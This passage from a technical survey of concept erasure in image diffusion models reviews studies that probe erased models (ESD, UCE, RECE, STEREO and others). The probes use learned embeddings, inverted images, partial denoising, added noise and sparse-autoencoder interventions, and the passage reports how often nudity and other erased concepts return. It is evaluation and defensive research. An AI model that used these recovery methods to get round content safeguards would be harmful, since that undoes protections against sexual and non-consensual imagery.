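| FID after erasing nudity | 12.39 | 31.63 | 12.31 |

Obliviate erased more than EAR in all these tests and left image quality almost unchanged. Gore remained common, as violence had in earlier work on diffusion models. Results were better on Liquid, where gore fell from 87.65% to 39.06%.

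Erasure depended heavily on how the concept was worded. A longer description worked better for nudity, lowering the average rate on the generator Emu3-Gen from 27.78% to 4.76%. For the logo, the short phrase "Coca-Cola logo" worked better, leaving the branding in 4.14% of Emu3-Gen's images, compared with 91.19% for a detailed description of its lettering and colours.

Erasing several objects at once is still difficult. Shakibania and colleagues trained an adapter for each object and merged the adapters in Janus-Pro. Classifiers found none of the erased objects when one or two were erased, but found an average of 12.2% with three and 47.6% with five.

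### Suppressing concepts in released models

Black Forest Labs has applied a related idea to models it distributes. The model card for its 32-billion-parameter *FLUX.2-dev* describes several rounds of fine-tuning aimed at "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model", namely sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The fine-tuning covers both text prompts and requests to edit an uploaded picture, whereas most of the research above covers only text prompts.

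Black Forest Labs also filtered the training data, and the licence requires anyone who uses FLUX.2-dev to add filters or manual review. Shakibania and colleagues cite FLUX.2 as a sign that concept erasure has reached leading models. But the company does not name its technique, so its results are not evidence of how well ESD or any other published method works in practice.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports tests of five FLUX.2 models by an outside firm, Cinder, which used nearly 4,000 prompts and human reviewers. Fine-tuning reduced successful attempts to produce prohibited images by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The small klein models, which the company made with size and step distillation, did best. A few-step model can therefore be as safe as a slower one if its developer tests and corrects it during distillation. Black Forest Labs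 has since released open weights for a newer model, FLUX 3 Image Klein.

The tests did not directly measure whether the suppression survives further fine-tuning or an added LoRA. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing power needed to reintroduce the content. It also acknowledges that once the weights are public, it cannot withdraw every copy if someone finds a weakness.

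## Testing erased models with learned inputs and partial images

Most tests of edited models use text prompts, so they show only whether some wording brings the erased concept back. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) also uses learned text vectors, partial images and changes to the sampling process. It compares seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, with over 100,000 generated images. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau co-wrote both this paper and the ESD paper. *M-ErasureBench*, a benchmark from December 2025, tests ESD, UCE and Receler with learned vectors and with complete pictures converted back into noise. In both studies, ESD suppressed a concept much better when given the concept's name than when given a vector learned on the edited model.

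### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but prompting with the concept's name no longer guides the model towards it. In destruction-based removal, the name still guides the model towards the concept, but the edit has made images of it very unlikely with or without a prompt.

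Bayes' rule separates the two:

p(x|c) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model generates image x without a prompt, and p(c|x) measures how well the prompt c fits that image. Avoidance changes p(c|x), while destruction lowers p(x) for images of the concept.

Suppose a model draws a church in 2% of its images without a prompt, and the prompt "church" multiplies the odds of a church by 1,000, so that it produces one 95% of the time. Avoidance might cut the prompt's multiplier to 1, so that the prompt produces a church only 2% of the time, but another input that still multiplies the odds by 1,000 would produce one 95% of the time. Destruction might leave the multiplier at 1,000 and cut the unprompted rate from 2% to 0.001%. The prompt, or any other input of the same strength, would then produce a church about 1% of the time.

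Avoidance should therefore fail whenever a tester finds another way to make the model generate the concept. Destruction should hold up better but do more damage to similar concepts, because it changes what the model can draw and not just how it responds to a name. The images that replace the concept should vary after avoidance, because the name no longer guides the model towards anything in particular. After destruction, the name still guides the model towards the concept, so it should produce the nearest thing it can draw.

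ESD's derivation fits destruction, since it lowers P_θ(x) for images that show the concept. But the loss trains only the prediction for the concept's name, which suggests avoidance. Lu and colleagues classify both ESD-x and ESD-u as avoidance methods.

### Seven methods compared

The other methods in the study were UCE, RECE, STEREO, gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective on 500 pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise in them. Kumari and colleagues had found that this kind of training gradually turned images into noise, and Lu and colleagues limited it to 60 steps or fewer. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

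The table shows how often a ResNet-50 classifier's top prediction was the erased object, averaged over the ten objects. The last row gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the edit should have left unchanged.

| Test | ESD-x (%) | ESD-u (%) | UCE (%) | RECE (%) | Gradient ascent (%) | Task vector (%) | STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
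| Adversarial prompts | 21.0 | 16.6 | 26.8 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| Learned embeddings | 65.9 | 31.8 | 71.2 | 58.2 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Finishing an image, early handover | 37.8 | 32.5 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Finishing an image, later handover | 54.8 | 36.9 | 62.1 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 21.2 |
| Filling in a hidden area | 69.1 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 66.8 | 63.8 |
| Other concepts | 71.3 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 71.7 | 52.2 | 60.4 | 52.8 |

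All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, with only small differences between them, but their results differ widely on the other tests. Lu and colleagues trained their ESD models for 200 steps at twice the original learning rate, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had used 1,000 steps, so the results in the ESD columns may differ from those of the 2023 models.

### Learned embeddings

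A learned embedding tests whether any text vector can still make the edited model generate the concept. For ESD-x, the classifier recognised the erased object in 3.6% of images from ordinary prompts and 65.9% of images from learned embeddings. For ESD-u, the rates were 1.0% and 31.8%. ESD-u probably did better because its effect depends less on the text input.

Success on this test does not prove that the model had kept the concept, because the learned vector may carry some of the information itself. Textual inversion was invented to add particular objects to a model from a few pictures. However, the same search on models erased with gradient ascent produced the object only 0.6% of the time, which suggests that the vector is not enough on its own.

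Gradient ascent had also damaged the models in general, which would make any object harder to restore. But this damage cannot explain the rate of almost zero for erased concepts, because the classifier still recognised other concepts in 52.2% of the models' images.

### Images begun by the original model

In the next test, the original model runs the first few denoising steps and the edited model completes the image. This measures whether the edited model continues towards the concept once the image has started to form. The prompt still names the concept, and the test doesn't require a search for an unusual input. ESD-x produced a recognisable object in 37.8% of these images and ESD-u in 32.5%.

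The original model's steps partly explain this result, since early steps fix an image's layout. When the original model ran twice as many steps before handing over, the rate rose to 54.8% for ESD-x but only to 36.9% for ESD-u. With the earlier handover, the rate stayed below 4% for gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO, so the partial image did not determine the object by itself. For ESD, the edited model must have contributed a good part of what the classifier recognised.

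This comparison would be stronger with a control model that had never learned the object but could generate everything else normally. Models edited by gradient ascent are an imperfect substitute because they are also worse at generating other things.

### Filling in a hidden area

In the inpainting test, the edited model fills in the hidden middle of a picture of the erased concept. The classifier recognised the object in 77.7% of the original model's results and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those from the edited models, so the erasure method made little difference. Even with gradient ascent, where learned embeddings had almost completely failed to recover the concept, the figure was 61.7%.

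Most of each picture remained visible, so a classifier could often recognise a church from its outer walls or a truck from its wheels. Lu and colleagues therefore computed the CLIP score only for the filled-in area. The average was 29.5 for the original model, 26.8 for ESD-x, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u.

Those scores do not clearly separate the two kinds of erasure. An earlier version of the study, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, argued that destruction-based methods are significantly worse at inpainting. In the final results, STEREO filled the gap least like the original (22.7), followed by ESD-u, which the researchers classify as avoidance. The differences are also small compared with the standard deviation between images, which is about 3 points.

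### Added noise

Another test leaves the prompt unchanged and adds extra random noise during sampling. If an edit has only diverted the usual path from noise to image, the extra noise might push some images back towards the concept. The classifier recognised the object in 30.7% of the resulting images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE.

These rates are not directly comparable with those for ordinary prompts, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 images for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the concept. With ordinary prompts, ESD-u drew the object in 1.0% of images and ESD-x in 3.6%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one of 24 images showing the object would be about 21% for ESD-u and 59% for ESD-x. Attempts are not independent, because failures cluster in concepts that the edit handled badly, but selection alone could still account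 for much of the increase.

However, randomness seems to matter. Standard samplers that add a normal amount of noise at each step gave rates of about 20% for ESD-x and 13% for ESD-u, so an edit can look more complete with a deterministic sampler than with a random one.

Lu and colleagues support the noise probe with a proof sketch. It assumes that the edited model's predictions still contain traces of the concept for some partly denoised images, and concludes that random noise gives the sampler a non-zero chance of reaching those images. The measured rates are better evidence, because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion and a non-zero chance can be far too small to observe.

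The earlier version of the study reported CLIP scores for gradient ascent and task vectors in a similar noise test. Noise raised the average score by 6.9 points for both ESD variants, compared with 3.4 for task vectors and 1.8 for gradient ascent. This fits the predicted pattern, although all the scores ended up between 26 and 28.

### Guidance from a separate classifier

The final version of the study adds a probe in which a small classifier estimates whether a partly denoised latent shows the erased concept, and the classifier's gradient nudges the image towards a higher estimate. This tests whether the edited model can still turn such nudges into a convincing picture, and the test does not rely on the model's response to text. Lu and colleagues found traces of erased concepts even in models that had resisted the other probes.

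That finding is evidence against "destruction" in the strict sense. But some of the information about the concept comes from outside the edited model, as it does with inpainting, because the classifier learned from examples what the concept looks like.

### What appears in place of the concept

Lu and colleagues also generated images from the concept's name at successive stages of erasure. With ESD, the concept disappeared fairly abruptly, and varied images replaced it. With gradient ascent and task vectors, it degraded gradually and tended to turn into one particular nearby concept. In the earlier version of the study, they called these replacements "memory sinks". The original model could produce the same replacements, so the edits had redirected the name to something the model could already draw.

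This helps explain an odd result for ordinary prompts. Of all seven methods, gradient ascent produced the images with the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept (24.3, compared with 20.9 for ESD-u), yet the classifier almost never recognised the concept in them. Images of something closely related to the erased object would produce both results.

### Resistance and its cost

Gradient ascent and STEREO were the hardest to bypass with text inputs, but they did the most damage to other concepts. The classifier recognised other concepts in about 52% of their images, compared with about 71% for the two ESD variants. An earlier project page for *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* presents this as a general trade-off, in which methods that destroy a concept are harder to bypass but do more damage to other concepts.

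The two methods work very differently, though. STEREO simultaneously steers the model away from many inputs that restore the concept.

On unfinished images, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the switch from the original model to the erased one came later, while the rate for gradient ascent rose only from 1.1% to 3.2%. STEREO seems to have blocked most ways of generating the concept through text without removing the model's ability to complete a partial image of it. Its low rate for learned embeddings agrees with the earlier tests on nudity.

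High collateral damage may be avoidable. *SuMa* aims to match STEREO's robustness while producing better images. It replaces the whole range of representations linked to a concept with those of a closely related concept, turning a garbage truck into a semi-trailer truck, for example. This resembles the replacements that follow gradient ascent, except that the developer chooses the replacement.

### Results that do not fit the distinction

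Several methods resist one kind of probe and fail another. RECE let through 7.2% of adversarial prompts, about as few as gradient ascent, but 58.2% of learned embeddings. Models erased with task vectors resisted both, but still completed partial images into recognisable pictures of erased objects. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division is not absolute and recommend testing with several kinds of probe.

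ESD-u's robustness is also hard to rank. It was about half as vulnerable to learned embeddings as ESD-x but nearly as likely to complete a partial image of the erased object. Its ranking against gradient ascent changed between versions of the study. In the earlier version, adversarial prompts produced images less similar to the erased concept with ESD-u than with gradient ascent (CLIP scores of 25.5 and 26.6). In the final version, the order reversed (27.8 and 26.0).

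Avoidance and destruction are better seen as two ends of a range than as separate classes, because an edit can mainly change the model's response to a concept's name while also slightly lowering the concept's unconditional likelihood. ESD does this to some extent whenever training on the name also shifts predictions for other inputs.

Resistance to probes is also weak evidence that a concept has gone from the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports how much several erasure methods changed the structure that stores a concept in small test networks, using cosine distance, which is 0 for an unchanged direction and 1 for an unrelated one. Gradient ascent changed the structure by at most 0.002, task vectors by at most 0.017, and PPD by about 1. These networks are far simpler than Stable Diffusion and do not generate images, so the result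 may not carry over. But it shows that gradient ascent can suppress a concept's output while leaving its stored form almost intact, which is a reason to audit a model's internal behaviour as well as probing it.

Lu and colleagues study only objects and artistic styles, leaving actions, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence to later work. They also point out that the ideal result of erasure is often unclear. For example, it is debatable whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should still be able to imitate Edvard Munch's.

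### M-ErasureBench

M-ErasureBench compares text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted images as inputs. The researchers erased each of ten everyday classes, such as "airplane" and "dog", from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the basic test, they generated 150 images per class and used the object detector GroundingDINO to check whether the erased class appeared. Before erasure, the model drew the requested object in 96.1% of images.

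An inverted image is a picture converted back into noise that would produce it. Inversion finds this noise by reversing sampling, the calculation that turns noise into a picture. Image-editing tools use inversion to change a photograph while keeping most of it intact. The test measures whether the edited model generates the erased object again when it starts from an inverted image.

| Input | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
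|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.47 | 18.47 | 15.00 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.72 | 36.93 | 14.79 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.07 | 90.40 | 56.00 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.20 | 35.67 | 12.40 |
| Image inverted with the edited model, empty prompt | 92.87 | 94.93 | 94.40 |
| Image inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57.33 | 95.20 | 79.00 |
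| Image inverted with the edited model, concept named | 57.47 | 91.20 | 59.73 |
| Image inverted with the original model, concept named | 39.47 | 34.73 | 28.00 |

The rates for ESD are much higher than those Lu and colleagues reported, even for ordinary prompts. The classes, model training and criterion all differ. An image counts here if GroundingDINO detects the object anywhere in it, whereas Lu and colleagues' classifier had to rank the object above every other class.

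#### Learned embeddings in M-ErasureBench

For ESD and UCE, embeddings learned on the edited model restored the object in about nine out of ten images. Embeddings learned on the original model worked less than half as often. This supports the idea of avoidance, since the edit blocked many of the inputs that had produced the concept, but searching the edited model found new ones.

Access to the weights was not essential, however. When the researchers slightly altered the reference pictures to try to shift the learned vector's meaning, embeddings from the original model restored the object in 74.00% of ESD's images. Receler's rate barely changed, at 15.07%.

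Results differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Receler drew dogs in only 2.0% of images with ordinary prompts but in 92.0% with embeddings learned on the edited model. For birds, the rate rose only from 2.7% to 18.0%. A low rate with ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to a concept's rate with learned embeddings. With text prompts, automobiles were the hardest class to suppress for all three methods, possibly because cars vary so much in appearance. Huang and colleagues also had trouble suppressing this class in their own tests of Receler.

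#### How much the inverted image supplies

With an empty prompt and images inverted by the edited model, all three methods reproduced the object more than 92% of the time. This is weak evidence that the concept survived in the model. Inversion runs the generation process backwards, so running the same network forwards again nearly undoes it and returns something close to the original picture. This could happen even if the network would never draw that object from random noise. Testing pictures of objects the model had never learned would be a useful control, but the benchmark does not include one.

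The results are more informative when the original model does the inversion, because inversion and generation then use different networks. UCE still reproduced the object in 95.20% of images, probably because its edit hardly changes the response to an empty prompt. ESD's lower rate of 57.33% suggests that training on the concept's name also shifted the unconditional prediction, which the ESD loss does not control.

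A further test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of version 1.4 for the inversion. The rate rose to 89.93% for ESD and 90.47% for Receler but fell to 78.07% for UCE, although the paper describes the increase as consistent across methods. The match between the starting noise and the edited model affects the outcome, but in a direction that varies by method.

Naming the concept in the prompt made the object less likely to reappear, but the size of the effect depended on which model had inverted the image. With images inverted by the edited model, adding the name lowered the reappearance rate from 92.87% to 57.47% for ESD, but only from 94.93% to 91.20% for UCE. With images inverted by the original model, the name had its largest effect on UCE, lowering the rate from 95.20% to 34.73%, compared with 57.33% to 39.47% for ESD. All three methods gave the least protection when the prompt was empty.

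That weakness matters to a developer whether or not the model has retained the concept. Erasure does little to prevent edited pictures of a cartoon character if the model can redraw the character from an uploaded image. Wang and colleagues had found the same problem with ESD in their editing test.

#### The proposed remedy

M-ErasureBench also introduces a defence, IRECE, which acts during sampling and needs no further training. Partway through denoising, it uses cross-attention maps to find the region linked to the erased concept. It replaces that region with fresh noise, and the edited model then finishes the image:

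x_t* = (1 − M) ⊙ x_t + M ⊙ ξ

Here x_t is the partly denoised latent, ξ is random noise, and M is a mask like Receler's that equals 1 where the concept appears to be and 0 elsewhere.

When the prompt was empty and the edited model inverted the images, IRECE lowered the reproduction rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE. The abstract understates these results as a reduction of "up to 40%". In the sample images, the object disappeared or turned into something else, and the background stayed much the same.

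The remedy works less well for some classes and prompts. With ESD, the rate for trucks fell from 90.7% to 9.3%, but automobiles still appeared in 62.7% of images. When the prompt named the concept, the average reduction for ESD was only about 12 percentage points. A mask that is too wide removes nearby objects, and one that is too narrow leaves traces of the concept. Replacing the region too early disrupts the layout, and replacing it too late leaves visible seams.

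IRECE also needs a list of the concepts to look for, and its published results cover only inverted images, not learned embeddings. A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply IRECE to every request, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can skip it, as they can with SLD.

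## Measuring leakage by repeated sampling and from inside the model

Probes show whether an edited model can still draw an erased concept, but not how often it does so in normal use. Zhu measured that frequency by generating 1,500 images per model, then estimated how hard it would be to push each model into drawing the concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) added signals from the original model to the internal activations of edited models. Zhu concludes that ESD removes concepts deeply, but Shi and colleagues could often bring back concepts it had erased.

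### Leak rates for nudity

Zhu used four short prompts that ask for nudity outright, and separately generated one image for each of I2P's 931 sexual-content prompts. The leak rate is the share of images in which a detector finds the erased concept. The second detector is the whole-image classifier that Zhu earlier compared with NudeNet.

| Model | Explicit prompts, NudeNet (%) | 95% interval | Explicit prompts, second detector (%) | I2P, NudeNet (%) | I2P, second detector (%) |
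|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 | 86.5–89.8 | 44.3 | 19.7 | 22.2 |
| SLD | 85.5 | 83.7–87.3 | 43.1 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| UCE | 16.4 | 14.6–18.4 | 20.2 | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 8.3–11.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| RECE | 1.4 | 0.9–2.1 | – | 1.4 | 4.3 |

The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the probabilities of different numbers of hits in a fixed number of independent attempts. NudeNet flagged 147 of ESD's 1,500 images, which gives a 95% interval of 8.3% to 11.4%. If the true rate were 8.3%, a count of 147 or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 11.4%, a count of 147 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. If none of the 1,500 images were flagged, the upper limit would still be about 0.25%, so the test could not rule out a leak in one image out of 500.

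SLD did almost nothing against these prompts, with a rate less than three percentage points from the original model's. Zhu describes the two rates as statistically indistinguishable because their intervals overlap, but that is slightly too strong, since a standard test on the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.03.

The intervals cover random variation between images but not detector errors, which matter most when leaks are rare. Zhu estimated the effect of these errors by assuming that NudeNet catches 90% to 98% of nudity and correctly clears 95% to 99% of other images. The corrected rate is 12.3% to 17.3% for UCE and 0% to 0.45% for RECE, so most or all of RECE's flagged images could be false detections. The same correction gives about 5% to 10% for ESD.

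With explicit prompts, the choice of detector affects the rates much more than the ranking of the models. A third detector, based on CLIP, flagged at least 29% of the images from every model it scored but produced the same ranking. On I2P, the second detector put ESD slightly ahead of RECE, but the 0.4 percentage point gap is well within the uncertainty.

SLD's nudity rate was six times as high with explicit prompts as on I2P, and ESD's was five times as high. Zhu nevertheless calls methods that edit the weights, such as ESD, stable in contrast to SLD. The original model's rate rose by a factor of 4.5, so a fairer comparison is the share of its nudity that each method removed. By that measure, ESD was stable, removing 89% with explicit prompts and 90% on I2P, while SLD removed 3% and 28%.

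Zhu also counted leaks for objects, but did not include ESD. UCE's models still produced churches in 85.9% of images and garbage trucks in 76.7%, compared with 7.0% and 1.3% for RECE. An image counted as a leak if the class was among a ResNet-50 classifier's top five predictions, whereas most earlier tests counted only the top prediction.

### The least-action barrier

Counting leaks becomes impractical when they are very rare. Zhu's other measure, the least-action barrier, is the smallest total change to the noise predictions that makes the edited model generate the concept, with the weights and prompt held fixed.

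Suppose a model draws a church in 1% of its images, and a filter keeps only those images. Each one becomes 100 times as likely as before. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is the average logarithm of that ratio, log 100 ≈ 4.6. This equals −log 0.01, the negative logarithm of the original probability of drawing a church.

A theorem by Michelle Boué and Paul Dupuis connects this number to pushes during sampling:

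−log P(concept) = min E[½ ∫ ‖u_τ‖² dτ]

Here u_τ is the push at time τ, and the minimum is over all ways of pushing that always produce the concept. Because the pushes are squared, one large push adds more to the total than several small ones of the same total size. The push needed is almost zero for a concept the model frequently draws, and grows large as the concept becomes rarer.

The formula assumes a sampler that adds random noise at each step and an ideal search over all possible pushes. Zhu approximates it with a deterministic sampler and an optimiser that adjusts one push per denoising step. An optimised push can cause a false detection in a single model, so both CLIP and DINOv2, another image-recognition model, must detect the concept. The leak counts use different detectors, so any agreement between them and the barrier does not come from a shared detector.

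For nudity, the barrier was close to zero for the original model and SLD, 3.9 for UCE, 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE. A higher barrier was associated with a lower leak rate.

#### How well it predicts leakage

Zhu compared barriers with leak rates for 18 combinations of concept and erasure method, covering nudity and five objects. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that a higher barrier always came with a lower leak rate. Resampling the concepts gave a 95% interval of −0.92 to −0.69. In all 18 pairs of methods that had erased the same concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less.

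The totals make this result look like stronger evidence about ESD than it is. Only one of the 18 combinations uses ESD, the one for nudity, so ESD appears in only three of the 18 pairs. Eleven of the pairs include SLD, whose barrier is close to zero, and any measure that rated SLD as weak would rank most of those correctly. The other seven pairs compare methods that edit the weights, and the barrier ranked all seven correctly.

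A much simpler measure, the distance between a model's original and edited cross-attention weights, did almost as well as the barrier. It correctly ordered 18 of 19 pairs when the concept being tested was held out, while the barrier correctly ordered 18 of 18. The barrier has practical advantages, since it does not require the original weights and also works for SLD, which leaves the weights unchanged. But its success at prediction is not strong evidence that it measures how much of a concept remains.

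#### Why the numbers are not probabilities

The barrier approximation worked well in a two-dimensional test with known probabilities, but its scale does not carry over to Stable Diffusion. Taken literally, a barrier of 75.5 means that ESD's model would generate nudity less than once in 10³² images, but NudeNet flagged almost one in ten.

One reason is that the optimiser may not find the smallest push that works, so its result is only an upper limit on the true minimum. A longer search lowered several estimates by about 40%, and repeating a search from different starting points changed the result by 8 to 38 units. Averaging probably adds to the error, because Zhu averages the size of the push needed over several samples of starting noise, while leaks come mostly from the starting noise that needs the smallest push.

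Zhu therefore bases every claim on rankings, which work best within one concept. The UCE model for gas pumps had a higher barrier than ESD's nudity model (286 versus 75.5) but leaked more often (26% versus 9.8%). A developer can use the barrier to choose between two edits that remove the same concept, but not to certify that the concept is gone.

#### Using the results for repair

The optimised pushes also produce pictures of the concept, which show what an edit missed. Zhu converted these pictures and flagged images from the leak count into text vectors, then erased them with a closed-form edit. On 1,500 new images, UCE's leak rate for nudity fell from 16.2% to zero. Erasing the same number of random vectors lowered the rate to 1.4%, so much of the improvement did not depend on the audit.

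The audit made more difference for RECE's model of churches. The leak rate fell from 7.1% to 2.1%, whereas random vectors raised it to 8.8%. The repair still missed two of the four targets Zhu had set in advance, which were the upper limit on leakage and the amount of change to unrelated images. Zhu did not try the repair on ESD.

### SAE-Audit

At each location in an image, a diffusion model's activations form a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the network mixes many visual ideas together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that approximates this vector by combining a few entries, called features, from a learned dictionary. It is trained to make the combination match the vector as closely as possible. SAE-Audit represents each vector of 1,280 numbers with at most 32 features from a dictionary of 5,120.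 Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur.

Shi and colleagues trained the SAEs only on the original model's activations, then used them to describe both the original and the edited model. This lets them compare the two models feature by feature.

To find features related to a concept, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "a cat on a city street" and "a dog on a city street". They looked for features that responded strongly and consistently to "cat" in the original model but much less in the edited one. For example, a feature's activation might rise by 0.8 in the original model when "cat" replaces "dog", but by only 0.2 after erasure.

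The intervention adds the original model's missing responses for 30 such features to the edited model's activations while it generates an image. The added signal is the same for every test prompt and starting noise. The test scenes differ from those used to select the features.

#### The matched random control

Any large disturbance might undo a fragile edit, even if it is unrelated to the concept. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated each test as a control, assigning the same values to an equal number of randomly chosen features at the same strength. They counted a concept as recovered only if the selected features gave significantly higher detector scores than the control and a success rate at least 20 percentage points higher.

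The control proved necessary. For SDErasure, another erasure method in the study, random features alone brought bicycles back in 44% of images.

#### Results for ESD

Shi and colleagues tested 13 concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a detector found the concept in ESD models after the intervention. Without the intervention, all the figures were zero, and with random features none exceeded 8%.

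| Concept | Original model (%) | ESD-x (%) | ESD-u (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 74 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Truck | 100 | 96 | 79 |
| Fire hydrant | 100 | 69 | 18 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Monet | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat | 84 | 94 | 55 |
| Kirchner | 89 | 5 | 0 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 9 | 3 |
| ASICS logo | 78 | 9 | 0 |
| Stormtrooper | 100 | 78 | 50 |
| Spider-Man | 100 | 24 | 4 |
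| Nudity | 91 | 71 | 48 |

The intervention recovered 8 of the 13 concepts in ESD-x models and 5 in ESD-u models. Objects and nudity returned most often, while most styles and copyrighted concepts did not return.

ESD-u was at least as resistant as ESD-x for every concept, but some of the differences are uncertain because the samples are small. For nudity, the rates are 12 of 17 images for ESD-x and 12 of 25 for ESD-u. Their Clopper–Pearson intervals, about 44% to 90% and 28% to 69%, overlap considerably.

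These tests included only cases in which the edit had already suppressed the concept. In the initial check, ESD-x failed to suppress nudity in 32% of usable cases and ESD-u in 2%, which again supports using ESD-u for nudity. For cats, the failure rates were 37% and 31%, respectively. Shi and colleagues trained these models for only 200 steps.

The results also depend heavily on the layers where the intervention takes place. Shi and colleagues chose layers by two rules. One favours layers where the concept's effect is consistent across images, and the other favours those where the effect is large compared with the usual activity. With the consistency rule, the intervention recovered no concept from ESD-u. Bicycles appeared in only 3% of ESD-u's images with that rule, but in all of them with the other. The table gives the better result for each concept, chosen after seeing the test images,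 so it is optimistic. Shi and colleagues describe all the results as exploratory.

#### Texture without the object

A detector can report a concept when the image contains only part of it. Some images detected as cats showed only fur filling the picture. In the bicycle images, repeated bicycle frames often crowded out the person who was also in the prompt. Only 4% of the ESD-x images and 17% of the ESD-u images both contained a detected bicycle and stayed close enough to the edited model's original scene, as measured by CLIP.

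The high score for Seurat was also partly due to the labels available to the classifier. It had to choose among 40 artists and a few general labels, and Seurat was the closest match for almost any picture made of dots. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", ESD-x's rate fell from 94% to 19%.

Their most careful follow-up tested UCE rather than ESD. They fixed the entire procedure in advance and generated 48 new images intended to show cats. A cat was detected in seven of them with the intervention and in none with the random control, a difference of about 15 percentage points, which is below the 20-point margin required earlier. In a separate sample, human raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images with the intervention and two of 20 with the control. The effect is therefore real for this model, but probably smaller than the 76% that the first experiment found for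 cats and UCE.

#### Whether the signal supplies the concept

Shi and colleagues warn that the SAE and the added signal both contain information from the original model. The intervention may therefore supply some of the concept instead of uncovering what the edited model has kept.

In one test, they applied the signal for "cat" to an ESD-x model while prompting it for dogs. A detector found a cat in 29 of 40 images, compared with two without the intervention and three with random features. With prompts for trucks, it found a cat in five of 40. This suggests that the signal can introduce a cat that wasn't in the prompt, and that it does so more often in pictures of a similar animal.

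Not every signal from the original model has this effect. In another control, Shi and colleagues restored the original values of features whose response to the concept had survived the edit. This produced the concept in an average of 4% of images across all methods, compared with 22% for the weakened features at the same layers. The difference indicates which signals the edit had disrupted, but not how much of the resulting picture came from the edited model.

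Failure to recover a concept is equally hard to interpret. The SAE signal did not restore Monet's style in any ESD image, but a simpler signal, the average difference between activations with and without Monet in the prompt, restored it in 88% of ESD-u's images. The 0% in the table therefore means only that the SAE signal failed at the tested layers.

### How deeply ESD removes a concept

Zhu interprets ESD's high barrier as evidence that fine-tuning has removed the concept from the model's noise predictions. In a wider comparison of styles and objects, the average barrier was 258 for five ESD models, 146 for 13 UCE models and 4 for SLD. In a stricter version of the test, which required an image that both detectors accepted, the optimiser succeeded on all eight UCE models tested but on only two of the five ESD models. General damage to the ESD models does not seem to explain this difference,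 because their images for unrelated prompts matched the captions almost as well as the original model's did.

Lu and colleagues instead class both ESD variants as avoidance, meaning the model can still generate the concept but no longer does so when prompted with its name. Gandikota and colleagues' project page similarly describes an image generator that "directly avoids" the erased concept. Several differences between the tests could explain the disagreement.

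The choice of prompt probably matters most. Zhu calculates the barrier with the concept's name as the prompt, which is the same input that ESD trains on. At η = 1, the name steers the image away from the concept, and guidance amplifies the effect. A push towards the concept must first overcome this steering, so a model that only avoids the concept could also have a high barrier. In terms of Bayes' rule, the barrier reflects p(x|c), which can be low because the model rarely draws the concept at all or because the name no longer leads to it. Calculating the barrier with an empty prompt would better separate these explanations.

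Learned embeddings replace the concept's name, so they avoid the response the model was trained to give to that name. Shi and colleagues used them on an ESD-x model and recovered Van Gogh's style in all the test images, although their SAE signal had recovered it in only 12%. Zhu acknowledges that some models have a high barrier but resist text attacks weakly, and recommends using both kinds of test.

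The tests also differ in how much help they give the model. Zhu found that almost all of the push comes in the early, noisiest steps. When Lu and colleagues let the original model run the first steps, they supplied some of that push without penalty, and ESD models then completed a recognisable object about a third of the time. SAE-Audit likewise does not penalise the size of its added signal, whereas the barrier measures size.

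The studies also used different ESD models. Zhu used weights released by Gandikota and colleagues, which cover only nudity and artistic styles. The five ESD models in the wider comparison therefore probably all erased styles, and erased styles resisted SAE-Audit better than erased objects did. The released style models are ESD-x and the nudity model is ESD-u, but Zhu describes all the ESD weights as ESD-x, so there is some doubt about which variant had the 9.8% leak rate. Lu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues trained their own ESD models for 200 steps rather than the original 1,000, so these models may have erased concepts less completely.

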